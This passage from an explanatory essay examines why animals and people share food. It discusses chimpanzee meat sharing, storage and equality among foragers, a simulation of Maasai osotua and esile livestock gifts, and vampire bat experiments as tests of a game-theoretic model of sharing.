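The fit is weaker than it looks because chimpanzees eat mostly fruit, so one that gets no meat can still forage and hunt the next day. There are also simpler reasons to share a large carcass. An owner who has already eaten plenty loses little by giving some away, and a big carcass is harder to guard. Carter and Wilkinson note that harassment often plays an important part in food sharing among primates. The difference between adult and infant prey doesn't show which explanation is right, because they all predict more sharing from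 a larger catch.

We can learn more from who receives the meat than from how much there is. Liran Samuni and colleagues reported in 2018 that social bonds make wild chimpanzees more likely to share, which we wouldn't expect if they were simply responding to begging. In a 2013 meta-analysis of studies of humans and other primates, Adrian Jaeggi and Michael Gurven found that individuals gave more food to those who gave to them. Neither kinship nor tolerated scrounging, in which owners give up food rather than fight over it, could fully explain this pattern. Like the balance of giving between bats, this is a correlation, so it doesn't show what would happen if a partner stopped giving.

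### Storage and equality among foragers

Hunters have good days and bad days, and fresh meat soon spoils, so sharing can insure hunters much as it insures farmers. The anthropologist Elizabeth Cashdan discussed equality among hunter-gatherers in a 1980 paper that Mazzolini and Celani cite. The Bushmen of southern Africa face strong social pressure to share, and anthropologists have suggested that this helps groups survive hard times. Communities that can accumulate food or other resources tend to be less equal.

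Mazzolini and Celani suggest that storage has the same effect as abundance in their model. A partner with plenty of stored food will stay healthy after a selfish division, so feeding them brings no later return. But insurance theory also predicts less sharing when people can store food. People who store food also have more property to protect and may live in larger settlements. The comparison supports the idea that people share more when they depend on each other, but it can't show whether they share to keep their partners fit to hunt or to receive food when their own luck is bad.

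### Livestock gifts among the Maasai

Besides *osotua* gifts, which create no debt, Maasai herders make loans called *esile*. The borrower must repay an animal with one at least as valuable. If the borrower doesn't repay, the lender may forgive the debt but from then on call them "Pasile" ("one whose debt I have forgiven") as a mild public rebuke.

*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) describes the herder simulation mentioned earlier, in which families followed either the need-based rule of osotua or the account-keeping rule of esile. Each family started with 70 animals and needed at least 64. Herds grew by about 3.4 per cent a year, but drought or disease sometimes killed some of the animals. Under the need-based rule, a family with fewer than 64 animals asked for the number it lacked, and its partner gave as many as it could without falling below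 64 itself. A family with 90 animals would give 14 to a family with 50, but a family with 70 would give only 6. Under the account-keeping rule, families also asked when they fell below 64, but the partner refused if an earlier debt was still unpaid.

Pairs that gave nothing lost their herds soonest. Giving according to need did better than keeping accounts, partly because a family that keeps accounts can't get more help if a second disaster hits before it has repaid the first gift. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that keeping accounts would work well if needs were predictable, for example if one partner always ran short on Tuesdays and the other on Fridays. Giving according to need also left families more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and 1 when one person has everything, was 0.42 under this rule, 0.52 with accounts and 0.58 without gifts.

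Need-based giving had its largest advantage when disasters struck in 5 to 10 per cent of years or killed 20 to 30 per cent of a herd. Under either rule, every herd survived when losses were very small and none survived when they were very large. Mazzolini and Celani's model has similar limits.

An osotua partner gives just enough to restore a viable herd. Similarly, a self-interested player in the model who could choose any division would give just enough to keep a partner healthy. Both rules produce equal shares only by coincidence.

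The simulation compares pairs in which both partners follow fixed rules, so it doesn't establish that giving is best for each family. Aktipis and colleagues call the need-based rule "dominant", but it doesn't strictly dominate account-keeping, because a family whose partner keeps accounts does better by keeping them too. They also found that neither rule reliably beat giving nothing unless families granted at least 80 per cent of the requests they could meet. A family that accepted gifts but never gave any might do better still, at least until its partner's herd failed.

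Real herders have some protection against such cheating. People can see how many animals their neighbours have, so it is hard to pretend to be poor. A family could hide its wealth by keeping animals in somebody else's herd, but this seems to be rare. Among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders in Kenya, the number of animals they kept and the number they owned had a correlation of 0.98. Maasai also take osotua relationships very seriously and say that nobody can break them, which gives people good reason to choose their partners carefully.

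### Equal turns, plenty and time together

Mazzolini and Celani's model predicts more sharing between partners who gather equally often. Vampire bats seem to do the opposite, since most of the donations Wilkinson saw in the wild were from mothers to pups, and young bats fail to feed almost five times as often as adults. Kinship explains this exception, so a fair test would need unrelated adults. The fasting experiments can't provide one, because the researchers made the bats take turns going hungry. Mazzolini and Celani propose keeping one bat in the roost so that its partner does all the gathering. If the partner then shared less, this would support both their model and remembered exchange, because a bat that never gathers has no food to give back.

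The model also predicts that sharing will stop when food is either too scarce or too plentiful. Wilkinson's explanation for why wild bats were choosier than Carter's captives is that wild bats rarely have much food to spare, which fits the lower limit. In the model, plenty ends sharing only if a selfish division still leaves the partner with enough. The captives' generosity is consistent with this upper limit, even though they had all the food they needed, because a fasted bat gets nothing unless another bat feeds it. Researchers could test the upper limit by giving hungry bats increasing amounts of blood before returning them to the group and seeing when donations stop.

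The evidence best fits the prediction that longer relationships favour sharing. Carter and Wilkinson caught five females at sites in Trinidad that were 20 to 90 kilometres apart and housed them together. The bats never fed each other in three sets of trials over about five weeks, although they groomed each other more over time and eventually began to beg. Adult males don't form stable associations or share food in the wild, but they do share food in captivity, where they can't leave.

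The Panama experiment complicates this pattern. When strangers in the small cages shared food, they first did so after 18 days on average, compared with 232 days in the large group. Time together can't explain this difference. The bats in the small cages had few or no other partners, and Barclay's rule implies that a partner is worth more when nobody can replace it.

The discount factor in Mazzolini and Celani's model measures how long partners can expect to stay together, whereas these studies mostly measure how long they have already been together. The two are usually correlated in a stable roost, but a long shared past also gives bats time to build trust and remember favours. A direct test would have to change how long a pair can expect to stay together without changing their history. An experimenter can do this with human players by announcing the chance of another round, but a bat would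 have to learn that chance from experience.
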